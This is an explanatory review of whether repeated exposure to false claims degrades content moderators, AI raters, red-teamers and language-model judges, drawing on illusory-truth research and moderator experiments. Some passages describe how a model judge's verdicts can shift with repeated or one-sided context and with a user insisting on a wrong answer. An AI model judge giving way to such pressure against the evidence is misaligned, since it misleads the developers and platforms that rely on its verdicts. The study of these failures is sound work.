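# Does repeated exposure to false claims corrupt human and AI overseers?

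## What could it mean for repetition to corrupt an overseer?

Companies that build AI systems or run online platforms need to check what those systems and their users produce. Some of the checkers are people, who score a chatbot's answers, remove videos that break a platform's rules, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving before its release. A growing share are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. An overseer is any person or model whose verdicts are used to train an AI system, or to check or filter its output or a platform's content.

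Much of what overseers review is false or manipulative, and the same claims tend to recur. Psychologists have found that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which they call the illusory truth effect. If this effect applies to overseers at work, reviewing false claims could gradually make them worse at catching falsehoods. Repetition might also affect language models used as overseers, since their answers depend on the text they are given, though the mechanism may be different.

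### What overseers see, and where their verdicts go

For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven TikTok content moderators and related staff in London. Moderators' decisions determine whether a video stays up, and TikTok also uses them to correct and train its automated detection systems. When two verdicts conflicted, a quality analyst settled the case. The company first set moderators a target of 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each. They had to watch every video to the end, mostly at double speed, and keep their accuracy above 90%. The targets counted videos rather than claims, so they don't show how often moderators saw the same false claim in a shift.

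Raters do similar work on the output of AI systems. Goreja (2025) reported that Google's raters score, rewrite and test the responses of products such as its Gemini chatbot. Their scores help refine the next version. They are often short of time too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

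Red-teamers attack a model on its developer's behalf. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the red-teamer plays a malicious user, draws harmful output from the model, documents the output and the harm it could do, and starts again. Developers use the findings to decide what to fix before release. Unlike moderators, who mostly observe harmful material, red-teamers help to create it, sometimes by adopting the outlook and coded language of an extremist group. One AI trainer quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) spent days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile to test Meta's safety guardrails.

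The remaining kind of overseer is the model judge, a language model instructed to score, compare, accept or reject material. It has no shifts or fixed quota, and its verdicts can be used directly to train other models. In the training method Constitutional AI, as summarised in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a model compares two responses using a written list of principles, and its preferences replace human harmlessness labels.

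Model judges are also taking over moderation. In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would keep the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models have already replaced half of all human review requests at the company. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported in late November that Meta staff had complained of wrongly removed posts and poor handling of nuance, but Meta says the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do.

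According to the heise report, the models' training data included human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. If years of exposure to false claims had distorted those decisions, the models could have learned the distortion along with the reviewers' skill.

### How a model judge works

A model judge starts from a prompt that an operator or researcher has assembled. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) prints a complete one. The prompt begins by describing the model as a careful evaluator of news summaries. It then gives a quality to rate (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance), a description of that quality, the source article and the summary, with an instruction to return a single number from 1 to 5.

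Other prompts set the task differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: scoring one response on its own, choosing the better of two, and scoring a response against a reference answer. The third format suits factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Prompts often include warnings. The prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lets the judge choose answer A, answer B or a tie, and instructs it to ignore the order and length of the answers.

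The model turns this text into a verdict one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) writes the step as

a_t ~ π(· | s_t), where s_t = (x, y_A, y_B, a_1, …, a_(t−1)).

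Here x is the question, y_A and y_B are the two answers being compared, a_1 to a_(t−1) are the tokens the judge has already produced, and π is the model, which assigns the probabilities. An ordinary program then searches the finished output for the verdict. In the news-summary case, it takes the first whole number between 1 and 5. If it finds none, it runs the judge once more with room for a longer reply.

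Everything to the right of the bar in that formula is the judge's context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. Any part of the context can shift the probabilities, so earlier items, a user's objections, and the judge's own previous verdicts can all affect its verdict on the current item if the operator leaves them there.

The model's output also depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A judge may accept a false claim after it is repeated fifty times in one session, but the session doesn't change the weights. If the same model is then given a fresh context with only the instructions and the item to judge, it computes exactly as it would have before the session. However, some systems save notes or old conversations and paste them into later sessions, where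 the saved text can continue to influence the model.

Training is different because it changes the model's weights. In the usual method for training judges, according to the same paper, the judge receives a reward of 1 when its final verdict matches a known correct label and 0 otherwise, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more probable. Whatever the judge learns this way, good or bad, is present in every later session and in every copy of the model. A temporary influence can also become lasting if a judge gives bad verdicts in a cluttered context and a developer uses those verdicts as training labels, which puts the error into another model's weights.

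People have no such division. A moderator cannot start Tuesday's shift in the state of mind she was in before Monday's, and what she read on Monday may stay with her for years.

### Changed beliefs and changed verdicts

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists altered personal beliefs as a possible result of prolonged exposure to disturbing material, but notes that little empirical research exists on red-teamers. A platform observes its moderators' verdicts, not their beliefs, and either can change without the other.

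A moderator may come to half-believe a conspiracy theory and still remove every video that promotes it, because the policy lists the theory by name. Her accuracy score would not change. The belief would affect her decisions only when the policy did not cover a new variant and she had to judge its plausibility herself. Another moderator, with 21 seconds per video, may begin to let doubtful claims through because she is tired, or because she has noticed which decisions the quality analysts overturn. Her verdicts would have changed even though she would still tell a friend that the claims were false.

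The distinction also affects the remedy. Rest, more time or a better incentive may help an overseer whose verdicts have changed but whose beliefs have not. They would do much less for one who now believes the claim.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, but comparing a judge's verdicts across contexts is enough for most practical purposes. If a judge accepts a claim at the end of a long, one-sided session but rejects it in a fresh context, the session changed the verdict but nothing lasting. If the judge also accepts the claim in a fresh context, and keeps accepting it under different wordings, the acceptance comes from its weights and is the closest thing a model has to a settled belief.

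### Two ways for verdicts to get worse

Suppose an overseer accepts more false claims this month than last. She may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or she may have become readier to accept claims of any kind. The first is a loss of discrimination and the second a threshold shift. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, separate them with two formulas that psychologists first used to study perception:

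d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of true claims the overseer accepts, and F is the share of false claims she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Discrimination, d', is 0 when the overseer accepts true and false claims at the same rate. The threshold, c, is 0 when she accepts false claims at the same rate as she rejects true ones, negative when she leans towards accepting, and positive when she leans towards rejecting.

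An overseer who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d' of 1.68 and a c of 0, since z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.20) = −0.842.

Suppose her discrimination falls, so that she accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The z values become 0.524 and −0.524, so d' is 1.05 and c stays at 0. She makes more mistakes than before, but she is still as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one.

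Suppose instead that only her threshold moves, and she accepts 91% of true claims and 37% of false ones. The z values are 1.341 and −0.332. Her d' is 1.67, almost unchanged from the start, while c has dropped to −0.50. She can still tell true claims from false ones as well as before, but she accepts claims on less evidence.

A plain accuracy score can hide this second change. If nine claims in ten in her queue are true, the original overseer gets 80% of her verdicts right. After the threshold shift she gets 88% right, although she now lets through nearly twice as many of the false claims. A test made up only of false claims would show that F has risen, but not why. A check on an overseer therefore needs enough true items and enough false ones. With few items, an overseer may well score exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite, and analysts then have to substitute a slightly less extreme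 figure.

Batailler and colleagues note that prior exposure could in principle lower d', lower c, or do both. The same mental process, in which each repetition makes a claim look more plausible, can produce different test results, depending partly on which claims the overseer has seen repeated. If true and false claims recur equally often, she accepts more of both, and the result looks like a threshold shift. If only the false claims recur, F rises while H stays the same. With H at 80% and F at 37%, d' falls to 1.17 and c to −0.25, and the overseer appears to have lost some of her ability to tell true from false.

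Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add that people accept claims that fit their own views more readily than claims that do not. Neither formula captures this factor when one pools all the items, so an overseer's average can stay the same while her verdicts on one political topic get worse.

### When repetition is evidence

Becoming more confident in a claim after hearing it several times is correct when each new report adds information. For example, five witnesses who each saw an accident are better evidence than one.

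Suppose an overseer puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then reads a report that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, which doubles the odds to 2 to 4. Five such reports from people who looked into the matter separately would double the original odds five times, to 32 to 4, a probability of 89%.

If the five reports are copies of a single original, only the original counts as evidence. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. An overseer who treats the copies as independent will be 89% sure of the claim, even though no step in her reasoning felt wrong.

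Real cases often fall between these two figures. Someone who passes on a story adds a little evidence if they checked it first and none if they didn't. Overseers have trouble telling which happened, because a moderation queue shows them posts with little of their history.

A red-teamer has asked the model for the falsehood, and the model would have produced the text whether the claim was true or not. The text therefore leaves the odds where they started, at 1 to 4, however many times she obtains it. The same holds for a model judge whose context contains one claim pasted in twenty times.

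Repetition can also make an overseer too suspicious. A moderator has good reason to reject claims more readily when nine-tenths of her queue is false. If she keeps doing this with a queue of mostly true claims, she will remove many that should have stayed up. Repetition corrupts an overseer when it shifts her verdicts, in either direction, further than the evidence warrants.

### Five routes

Several quite different processes could produce that result, and they often occur together. A user who tells a model judge the same falsehood ten times supplies repetition, a longer one-sided context and social pressure all at once, so an experiment has to vary one of these while holding the others still before its result says much about any of them. The routes are these:

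- An overseer meets the same false claim again and again, and it comes to seem truer for no other reason.
- The amount of text arguing for one side grows, and its bulk shifts the verdict even if no single claim recurs.
- A user, a colleague or another model insists on a wrong answer, and the overseer gives way.
- A developer trains a model on text that contains falsehoods, which changes the weights and so carries over into every later session.
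- A long run of similar verdicts, all rejections for example, tilts the next verdict whatever the next item contains.

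## How much does repetition raise belief in people, and what weakens it?

Psychologists have studied how repetition affects belief since 1977, when Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked participants to rate how true a list of plausible statements was. Some were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and some were false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). The participants returned for two more sessions, weeks apart, in which half of the statements were new and half were repeated. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for false statements as for true ones.

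### The standard experiment

In most later experiments, participants first read statements and then judge their truth in a separate phase. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) is typical. It used 128 trivia statements, half of them false, that a separate group of British adults had rated close to the middle of a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". In the exposure phase, each participant read 64 of these and sorted them by topic, such as geography or sport, which kept participants from asking themselves whether the statements were true. In the test phase, each participant rated the truth of 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

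The size of the illusory truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. Immediately after the exposure phase, it was 0.68 points (4.80 − 4.12). Each statement was repeated for some participants and new for others, so the difference can't come from what the statements claim.

### The average effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The studies used different rating scales, so the review converted each result into a common unit, g, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, with a small adjustment for sample size. The review left out experiments in which people saw or heard a statement several times before the test, so its average describes the effect of one earlier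 exposure.

That average was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new claim about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The shift in any single rating is probably smaller than this, because many studies average each participant's ratings before calculating g, and averages vary less than single ratings do, which makes g larger.

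In the first experiment in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026), participants judged statements true or false. One group judged 32% of obscure false statements to be true when the statements were new, and 42% when they had read them earlier in the session.

According to Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.37 when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. Their collection had many small studies with strong effects but few with weak or negative effects. The correction estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, but it becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

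Missing data are a further problem. The pooled studies yielded 366 estimates of the effect, and Ye and colleagues had to fill in the standard deviation for 136 of them. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that they abandoned a planned meta-analysis because of missing standard deviations. They argued that studies which report standard deviations may have been done more carefully than those which don't, so using figures from the former to fill gaps in the latter could distort the results. When Ye and colleagues tried high and low values for the missing figures, the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. This is reassuring about their method of filling gaps, but it doesn't fully answer the objection.

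It is much clearer that repetition raises belief than exactly how much it does. Henderson, Simons and Barr preregistered their analysis, tested 567 people, and found that 85% of them rated repeated statements as truer, on average, than new ones.

### Where the effect is larger or smaller

Ye and colleagues also estimate that the true effect varies across experimental conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. They tested whether features of the experiments could explain this variation. The table gives the effect in each condition, with the number of estimates in brackets. A veracity cue is any sign of whether a claim is true, such as a label, a correction or a note about the source.

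| Feature | Effect (g) and number of estimates | Difference after adjusting for the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Plain statements 0.41 (309); news headlines 0.17 (43); opinions and marketing claims 0.47 (12) | Smaller for headlines than for plain statements |
| Task at first exposure | Judging truth 0.10 (78); unrelated task 0.42 (213); only reading or listening 0.47 (73) | Smaller when people judge truth |
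| Veracity cue at first exposure | Cue that the claim is false −0.18 (40); no cue 0.43 (287); cue that it is true 0.70 (33) | Much smaller with a false cue; larger with a true cue, though not in every version of the analysis |
| Time on screen at first exposure | Up to 5 seconds 0.39 (77); longer 0.48 (92); reader's own pace 0.34 (179) | Larger above 5 seconds, though not in every version of the analysis |
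| General warning before exposure | Warned 0.34 (163); not warned 0.44 (41) | None reliable |
| General warning before the test | Warned 0.38 (66); not warned 0.37 (41) | None reliable |
| Delay before the test | None 0.46 (135); same day 0.33 (138); up to a week 0.36 (47); longer 0.25 (41) | Smaller on the same day than within a week |
| Wording of the repeat | Identical 0.36 (350); reworded 0.63 (16) | None reliable |
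| Truth of the claim | True 0.46 (83); false 0.33 (81); unverifiable 0.31 (12) | None reliable |
| Who judges what | Same people judge old and new claims 0.38 (361); separate groups 0.17 (5) | None reliable |
| Channel | Written 0.38 (257); spoken 0.30 (62); both 0.32 (17) | None reliable |
| Time allowed at the test | Up to 5 seconds 0.42 (29); longer 0.27 (19); own pace 0.37 (314) | None reliable |
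| Answer format | True or false 0.43 (91); rating scale 0.36 (269); slider 0.23 (6) | None reliable |
| Setting | Online 0.40 (196); in person 0.31 (169) | None reliable |

Together these features accounted for about 37% of the variation between studies.

The figure for headlines is probably a better guide to content moderation than the overall average, because most of the other estimates come from trivia. A g of 0.17 means that a repeated headline gets a higher rating than a new one about 55% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect is so small because researchers who study fake news seldom check that their headlines are hard to judge, and because a social media format may make readers warier.

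Rewording a claim did not reduce the effect of repetition on belief, so a moderator who sees twenty variants of a rumour may be affected as much as one who sees twenty copies. The share of true statements in the material also made no difference to the effect, which suggests that people don't automatically rely less on familiarity when most of what they read is false.

### More repetitions and longer gaps

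Overseers may meet a claim far more than twice. Hassan and Barber showed participants trivia statements 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were:

- 3.64 for new statements
- 4.26 for statements seen once before
- 4.78 for statements seen 9 times
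- 4.72 for statements seen 18 times
- 4.87 for statements seen 27 times

A single earlier exposure produced half of the total rise in belief, and going from 9 exposures to 27 added only 0.09 points. An experiment with up to 9 exposures gave a similar curve. Hassan and Barber describe it as logarithmic, meaning each further exposure adds less than the one before.

The experiments used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving participants with false beliefs. About 150 people signed up for each experiment, but fewer than 60 were usable because many dropped out or failed attention checks. The results also stop at 27 exposures, while a moderator could see a popular conspiracy theory hundreds of times. The flattening curve suggests that later exposures would matter little, but another process, such as irritation, could have a stronger effect by then.

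There is some evidence that repetition raises belief less when it looks like an attempt to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about the benefits of microcredit up to seven times. Repetition raised belief in the claim, but it also made readers trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief. A moderator who recognises a coordinated campaign might react the same way.

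The effect of a single exposure fades with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr tested their participants four times, using a different subset of the original 64 statements each time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The difference after a month was still statistically reliable, but very small.

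The pooled studies show a less regular decline, probably because different laboratories tested different delays with different materials. The month-long study is a better test because it followed the same people throughout. Even so, the size of the effect depends on the procedure. One exposure raised belief a week later by 0.27 points in that study and by 0.62 points in Hassan and Barber's experiment, which used a shorter scale. Neither study shows how quickly the effect would fade after months of regular exposure, and an overseer who sees the same claim every few days would not go a month without seeing it.

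### Knowledge and absurdity

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants demonstrably knew. For example, repetition made the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal more credible, although most people know that the cheetah is faster. Researchers had long assumed that repetition influences people only when they don't know the answer.

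In Schmidt and Heck's data, knowledge reduced acceptance of falsehoods but did not stop repetition from raising it. Their better-known material included plain falsehoods, such as the claim that Lyon is the capital of France. Participants in the group described earlier called 15% of the well-known falsehoods true when they were new and 25% when they were repeated, both far below the 42% for obscure falsehoods.

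Researchers disagree about why. One model holds that people search their memory for the answer first and fall back on familiarity only when the search fails. In the rival model, familiarity sometimes decides the matter before any search takes place. Write k for the probability that a person's memory supplies the right answer when she searches it, and r for the probability that familiarity decides. As before, H is the share of true claims she accepts and F the share of false ones. The models then predict different gaps between the two:

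Knowledge first: H − F = k

Familiarity first: H − F = (1 − r) × k

If people search their knowledge first, familiarity affects only the claims for which that search failed. It raises acceptance of true and false claims by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at k. If familiarity comes first, it sometimes prevents people from using what they know, and the gap shrinks as r grows. The dispute is about whether repetition only lowers an overseer's threshold for accepting claims or also makes her worse at telling true claims from false ones.

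For well-known statements in the same group, people judged 71% of true statements and 15% of false ones to be true when the statements were new, and 75% and 25% when they were repeated, so the gap fell from about 56 points to 50. In signal detection terms, d' (discrimination) fell from 1.58 to 1.34, and c (the threshold for judging a statement true) fell from 0.24 to about 0. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest a clear threshold shift and a modest loss of discrimination. Across the three experiments, the gap shrank in five of six such comparisons, by roughly 4 to 8 points.

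Schmidt and Heck also read their results as favouring a loss of discrimination, but they could not rule out a knowledge-first model in which people find it easier to confirm a true statement than to refute a false one. People would then guess on more of the false statements, so the same increase in readiness to answer "true" would raise F more than H.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) more strongly supports the knowledge-first model. A reanalysis of seven earlier data sets, with the same allowance for false statements, found that the two models did about equally well. Two new experiments, with 324 participants in all, were designed to distinguish between them. The first added absurd falsehoods that anyone would reject. Repetition still increased acceptance of these, but the standardised effect was only 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and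 0.37 for true statements. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

The second experiment is less convincing. Before each statement, participants read either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one. The helpful facts made them much better at telling true statements from false ones, yet the effect of repetition stayed the same size. The knowledge-first model fitted the data better than its rival, but its predictions still differed significantly from the results.

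Both sides can agree that certainty reduces the effect of repetition but doesn't always remove it. An overseer is safest from repetition with claims she knows to be absurd, which she was also least likely to accept anyway. Intelligence and motivation seem to offer little extra protection. Ye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the effect was about as strong in people with high cognitive ability as in others, and in which paying people for correct answers did not remove it.

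### Claims that people oppose

People can disagree with a claim without knowing that it is false. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested in two experiments whether people resist repeated claims that go against their convictions. Participants read claims about climate and weather for eight seconds each, spent 15 minutes on other tasks, and then rated old and new claims on a scale from 1 to 6.

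The main analysis covered only people who accepted climate science. In the larger experiment, 110 such people gave sceptical claims an average rating of 3.18 when the claims were new and 3.78, past the midpoint of the scale, when they were repeated. Their average rating of claims in line with climate science rose from 3.70 to 4.56. The difference between the two increases was not statistically reliable.

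Participants also took a survey that sorts people by their concern about climate change. Among the 36 in the most alarmed category, repetition raised ratings of sceptical claims from 2.97, which is mild disbelief, to 3.50, the exact middle of the scale. This change is far from enough to make them sceptics, and the estimate is very uncertain. Each person rated only four sceptical claims, and the confidence interval for the standardised effect runs from 0.05 to 0.72. The delay was 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the change would have lasted until the next day.

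### Explanations: ease and connection

The most common explanation is processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to read or recall a statement. A statement is easier to read the second time. Much of what people hear repeatedly in ordinary life is true, so they learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. In the experiment, the ease comes only from the exposure phase, but participants still treat it as information about the claim. Hassan and Barber point to experiments without repetition, in which people rated statements as truer when the font was legible or the speaker was easy to understand.

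If people learn this link between ease and truth, they should be able to unlearn it. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood. A moderator might learn the same association from a queue where familiar claims are nearly always false.

The referential theory explains repetition's effect on belief by the links between ideas in memory. For example, the statement that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days links an animal, a biological process and a number. Reading it strengthens these links, so when the reader sees the statement again, its parts fit together better in her memory. She takes this coherence as a sign that the statement is true.

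The fluency account and the referential theory overlap, because a statement whose parts fit together is also easier to process. Researchers can test them separately by printing a statement in a stronger colour contrast, which makes it easier to read but should add no new links in memory. Truth ratings should then rise under the fluency account and stay the same under the referential theory. Schmidt and Heck describe the results of such experiments as mixed.

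Another method is to repeat the parts of a statement but change how they relate to each other. Ye and colleagues report that Udry and Barber did this and found no illusory truth effect when the two versions connected the same ideas in inconsistent ways. That favours the referential theory, because if fluency drove the effect, the familiar words should have made the second version easier to process and so more believable. A defender of fluency could answer that ease of grasping the meaning matters more than ease of recognising the words, but the two accounts then become hard to tell apart. Both predict the flattening curve for repeated exposure, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

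On a third view, which *Illusory implications* attributes to Gilbert, people believe any idea when they first entertain it and can only reject it afterwards. Even incidental exposure would then change what they believe. On the fluency account, people may rate a claim as truer because it feels familiar, without coming to believe it. A truth rating alone can't distinguish these cases, so the experiments described here are stronger evidence that repetition changes verdicts than that it changes beliefs.

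### Judging truth at the first encounter

The size of the illusory truth effect depends heavily on what people do when they first see a claim. It averaged 0.42 when they did something unrelated to judging its truth, such as rating how interesting it was, but only 0.10 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23) when they judged whether it was true, which researchers call an accuracy focus. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* extends the finding to settings with little and with much advertising, and other researchers have tested it on professional moderators.

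An accuracy focus may work by making people search their memory for relevant facts. Hassan and Barber note that it helped in a study by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, at least when participants had the knowledge to check the claim. It may also work because people remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it. In that case, someone who wrongly accepted a claim the first time would probably accept it again.

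The protection does not seem to last. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014) had people judge whether statements were true when they first encountered them, then tested them after ten minutes and after a week. Henderson, Simons and Barr report that the study found no illusory truth effect at ten minutes but a standardised effect of 0.54 at one week. Ye and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, say the protection lasts up to about two days. Their own data could not confirm this because too few studies combined each kind of task with each length of delay. The evidence that the protection fades is reasonable, but the two-day figure is only approximate.

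The original experiment from 1977 is consistent with this. Its participants rated the truth of statements in every session, and their ratings of repeated statements still rose from the first session to the second and from the second to the third. Judging truth each time did not stop repetition from raising belief over a period of weeks, at least for statements they could not check.

Many overseers do not judge whether claims are true. A moderator who checks a video for nudity, or a rater who scores a chatbot's answer for politeness, is doing a task unrelated to any factual claims in the material. Their working conditions would be closer to those in which the effect averaged 0.42.

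### Warnings, corrections and labels

General warnings that some statements would be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition, whether researchers gave them before the exposure phase or before the test. This result is weaker than it looks, because Ye and colleagues could not establish whether participants had received a warning before exposure for 162 of the 366 estimates, or before the test for 259. They also note that Jalbert and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment where participants were warned before reading the statements.

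Specific information about a claim works much better. When participants learned during or after the exposure phase that particular statements were false, the average effect was −0.18, meaning that they later rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. The result varied with the form of the information, as the breakdown in the supplement shows:

| Sign that a claim is false | Remaining effect (g) | 95% interval | Estimates |
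|---|---|---|---|
| Correction after the exposure phase | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |
| Correction straight after each judgement | −0.58 | −1.12 to −0.04 | 2 |
| Source known to be unreliable | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| A "false" label | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
| No sign | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |

Labeling claims as false did not reliably reduce the illusory truth effect, and an effect of 0.27 remained. The main article reports "no reliable effect" for these labels, with a g of 0.04. The supplement shows that 0.04 is the estimated change in the illusory truth effect compared with having no cue, after adjusting for other features of the studies, rather than the size of the effect that remained.

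These five estimates are only weak evidence that labels fail. The confidence interval for the change runs from a reduction of 0.29 to an increase of 0.38, so labels could still have a useful benefit. Their wording may also matter. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which a label saying that fact-checkers disputed a claim did little, while a plain "false" label eliminated the effect.

Corrections have the strongest results, but these also rest on few estimates, and timing may explain part of their advantage. Ye and colleagues counted a correction as delayed if it came at the end of the exposure phase or at the start of the test, so some participants learned which statements were false just before rating them. An overseer who received a correction weeks ago would have to remember it.

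## Do moderators and red-teamers come to believe what they review?

Overseers review false claims for a living, with rules to apply and little time for each decision. Experience might make them harder to fool than volunteers in a trivia experiment, or the volume of false material might make them more likely to believe it. Several years before researchers ran an experiment on the question, journalists reported that moderators were starting to believe conspiracy theories.

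### Reports from a moderation site

For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a Phoenix office where about 1,000 people moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Cognizant. One said he had seen so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to agree with them. Another had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators were horrified at first, but some began to doubt the official account as more conspiracy posts reached their queues.

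In an interview for NPR's *Propaganda, Hate Speech, Violence*, Newton said that most of the employees he talked to had started to believe some of the theories they reviewed. Some told him they knew these theories were false, but said the videos were persuasive and they saw them all the time.

These accounts are good evidence that some moderators' beliefs changed while they had the job, but weak evidence that repeated exposure was the cause. Newton spoke to about one employee in eighty, and not to a random sample. Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019) suggests that any workplace of that size has one or two conspiracy enthusiasts, and that the reporter may have sought them out because they made a better story. If 3% of adults held such a theory, for example, an office of 1,000 would have about 30 believers before anyone had reviewed a post. Newton had no survey of the staff from when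 they were hired to compare with.

This objection works well for the auditor who walked the floor telling colleagues that the Earth is flat, since he may have believed it when he arrived. It works less well for Randy, who described changing his mind on the job. But even in his case several other causes are possible:

- The auditor was actively trying to recruit believers, so some moderators heard the theories from a colleague as well as from their queue.
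- After Parkland, moderators searched the web for more about the theories when they should have been working, and so chose to see more of them than the job required.
- Non-disclosure agreements discouraged employees from discussing their work with friends and family, who might have argued back.
- The work was frightening and exhausting. Randy had diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and generalised anxiety.

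A follow-up article in The Verge discusses the last of these. In it, Mike Wood, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, says that existing research had not assessed how repeated exposure to them affects people's beliefs. Research had, however, linked belief in conspiracy theories to stressful life events and a feeling of lost control. An anxious moderator might therefore believe a theory after seeing it only once.

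Slate Star Codex also asks why moderators didn't come to believe the debunkings instead, and suggests that perhaps nobody reports those for review. If so, moderators see many arguments for conspiracy theories and very few against them. Reading so many one-sided arguments could change a moderator's mind even if she never saw the same claim twice.

### Experiments with working moderators

To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher has to randomly choose which claims each moderator sees beforehand. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) did this in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, with staff of TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. They knew of no earlier study of the illusory truth effect in professional moderators. The participants worked mainly in India and the Philippines, had been with the company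 for at least three months, and took part during a shift. The study recruited 239 people, and 199 finished.

The study used 48 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. Each moderator first rated how interesting a random 16 of these were, eight true and eight false. After completing some questionnaires, the moderator rated the accuracy of all 48 headlines on a scale from 1 ("definitely inaccurate") to 6 ("definitely accurate").

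Moderators rated the repeated headlines 0.10 points more accurate than the new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). Seeing a headline once before raised the share they put on the "accurate" side of the scale from 45.3% to 48.5%.

The abstract describes this result as a 7.1% increase in belief after exposure to false claims, but the 7.1% is a relative increase (3.2 points divided by 45.3) and covers true and false headlines together. The exposure was the experiment's interest-rating task, not the moderators' own work.

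Repetition raised ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, which suggests that it lowered moderators' threshold for judging any headline true. Based on the pooled percentages, this threshold (c) fell by roughly 0.08, about a third of the fall in Schmidt and Heck's experiment with well-known trivia. The evidence that moderators remained as good at telling true from false is weaker. On average, they rated true headlines 0.66 points above false ones. Repetition narrowed this gap by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval from a narrowing of 0.13 to a widening of 0.07. That doesn't rule out a loss of discrimination as large as the one in Schmidt and Heck's data, where the gap shrank by about a tenth. At work, false claims may recur more often than true ones, so the same effect could raise their ratings more and appear as a loss of discrimination.

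Lin and colleagues then tested whether an accuracy focus would protect people. They recruited members of the public in India and the Philippines, where many moderators live, and later a new group of TaskUs moderators. They randomly assigned participants to rate the first 16 headlines for either interest or accuracy. Everything after that was the same for both groups.

| Participants | Effect of repetition after rating interest | Change in the effect when people rated accuracy first |
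|---|---|---|
| Moderators, first experiment (199) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15), true and false headlines | Not tested |
| Public in India (997) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17), false headlines | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
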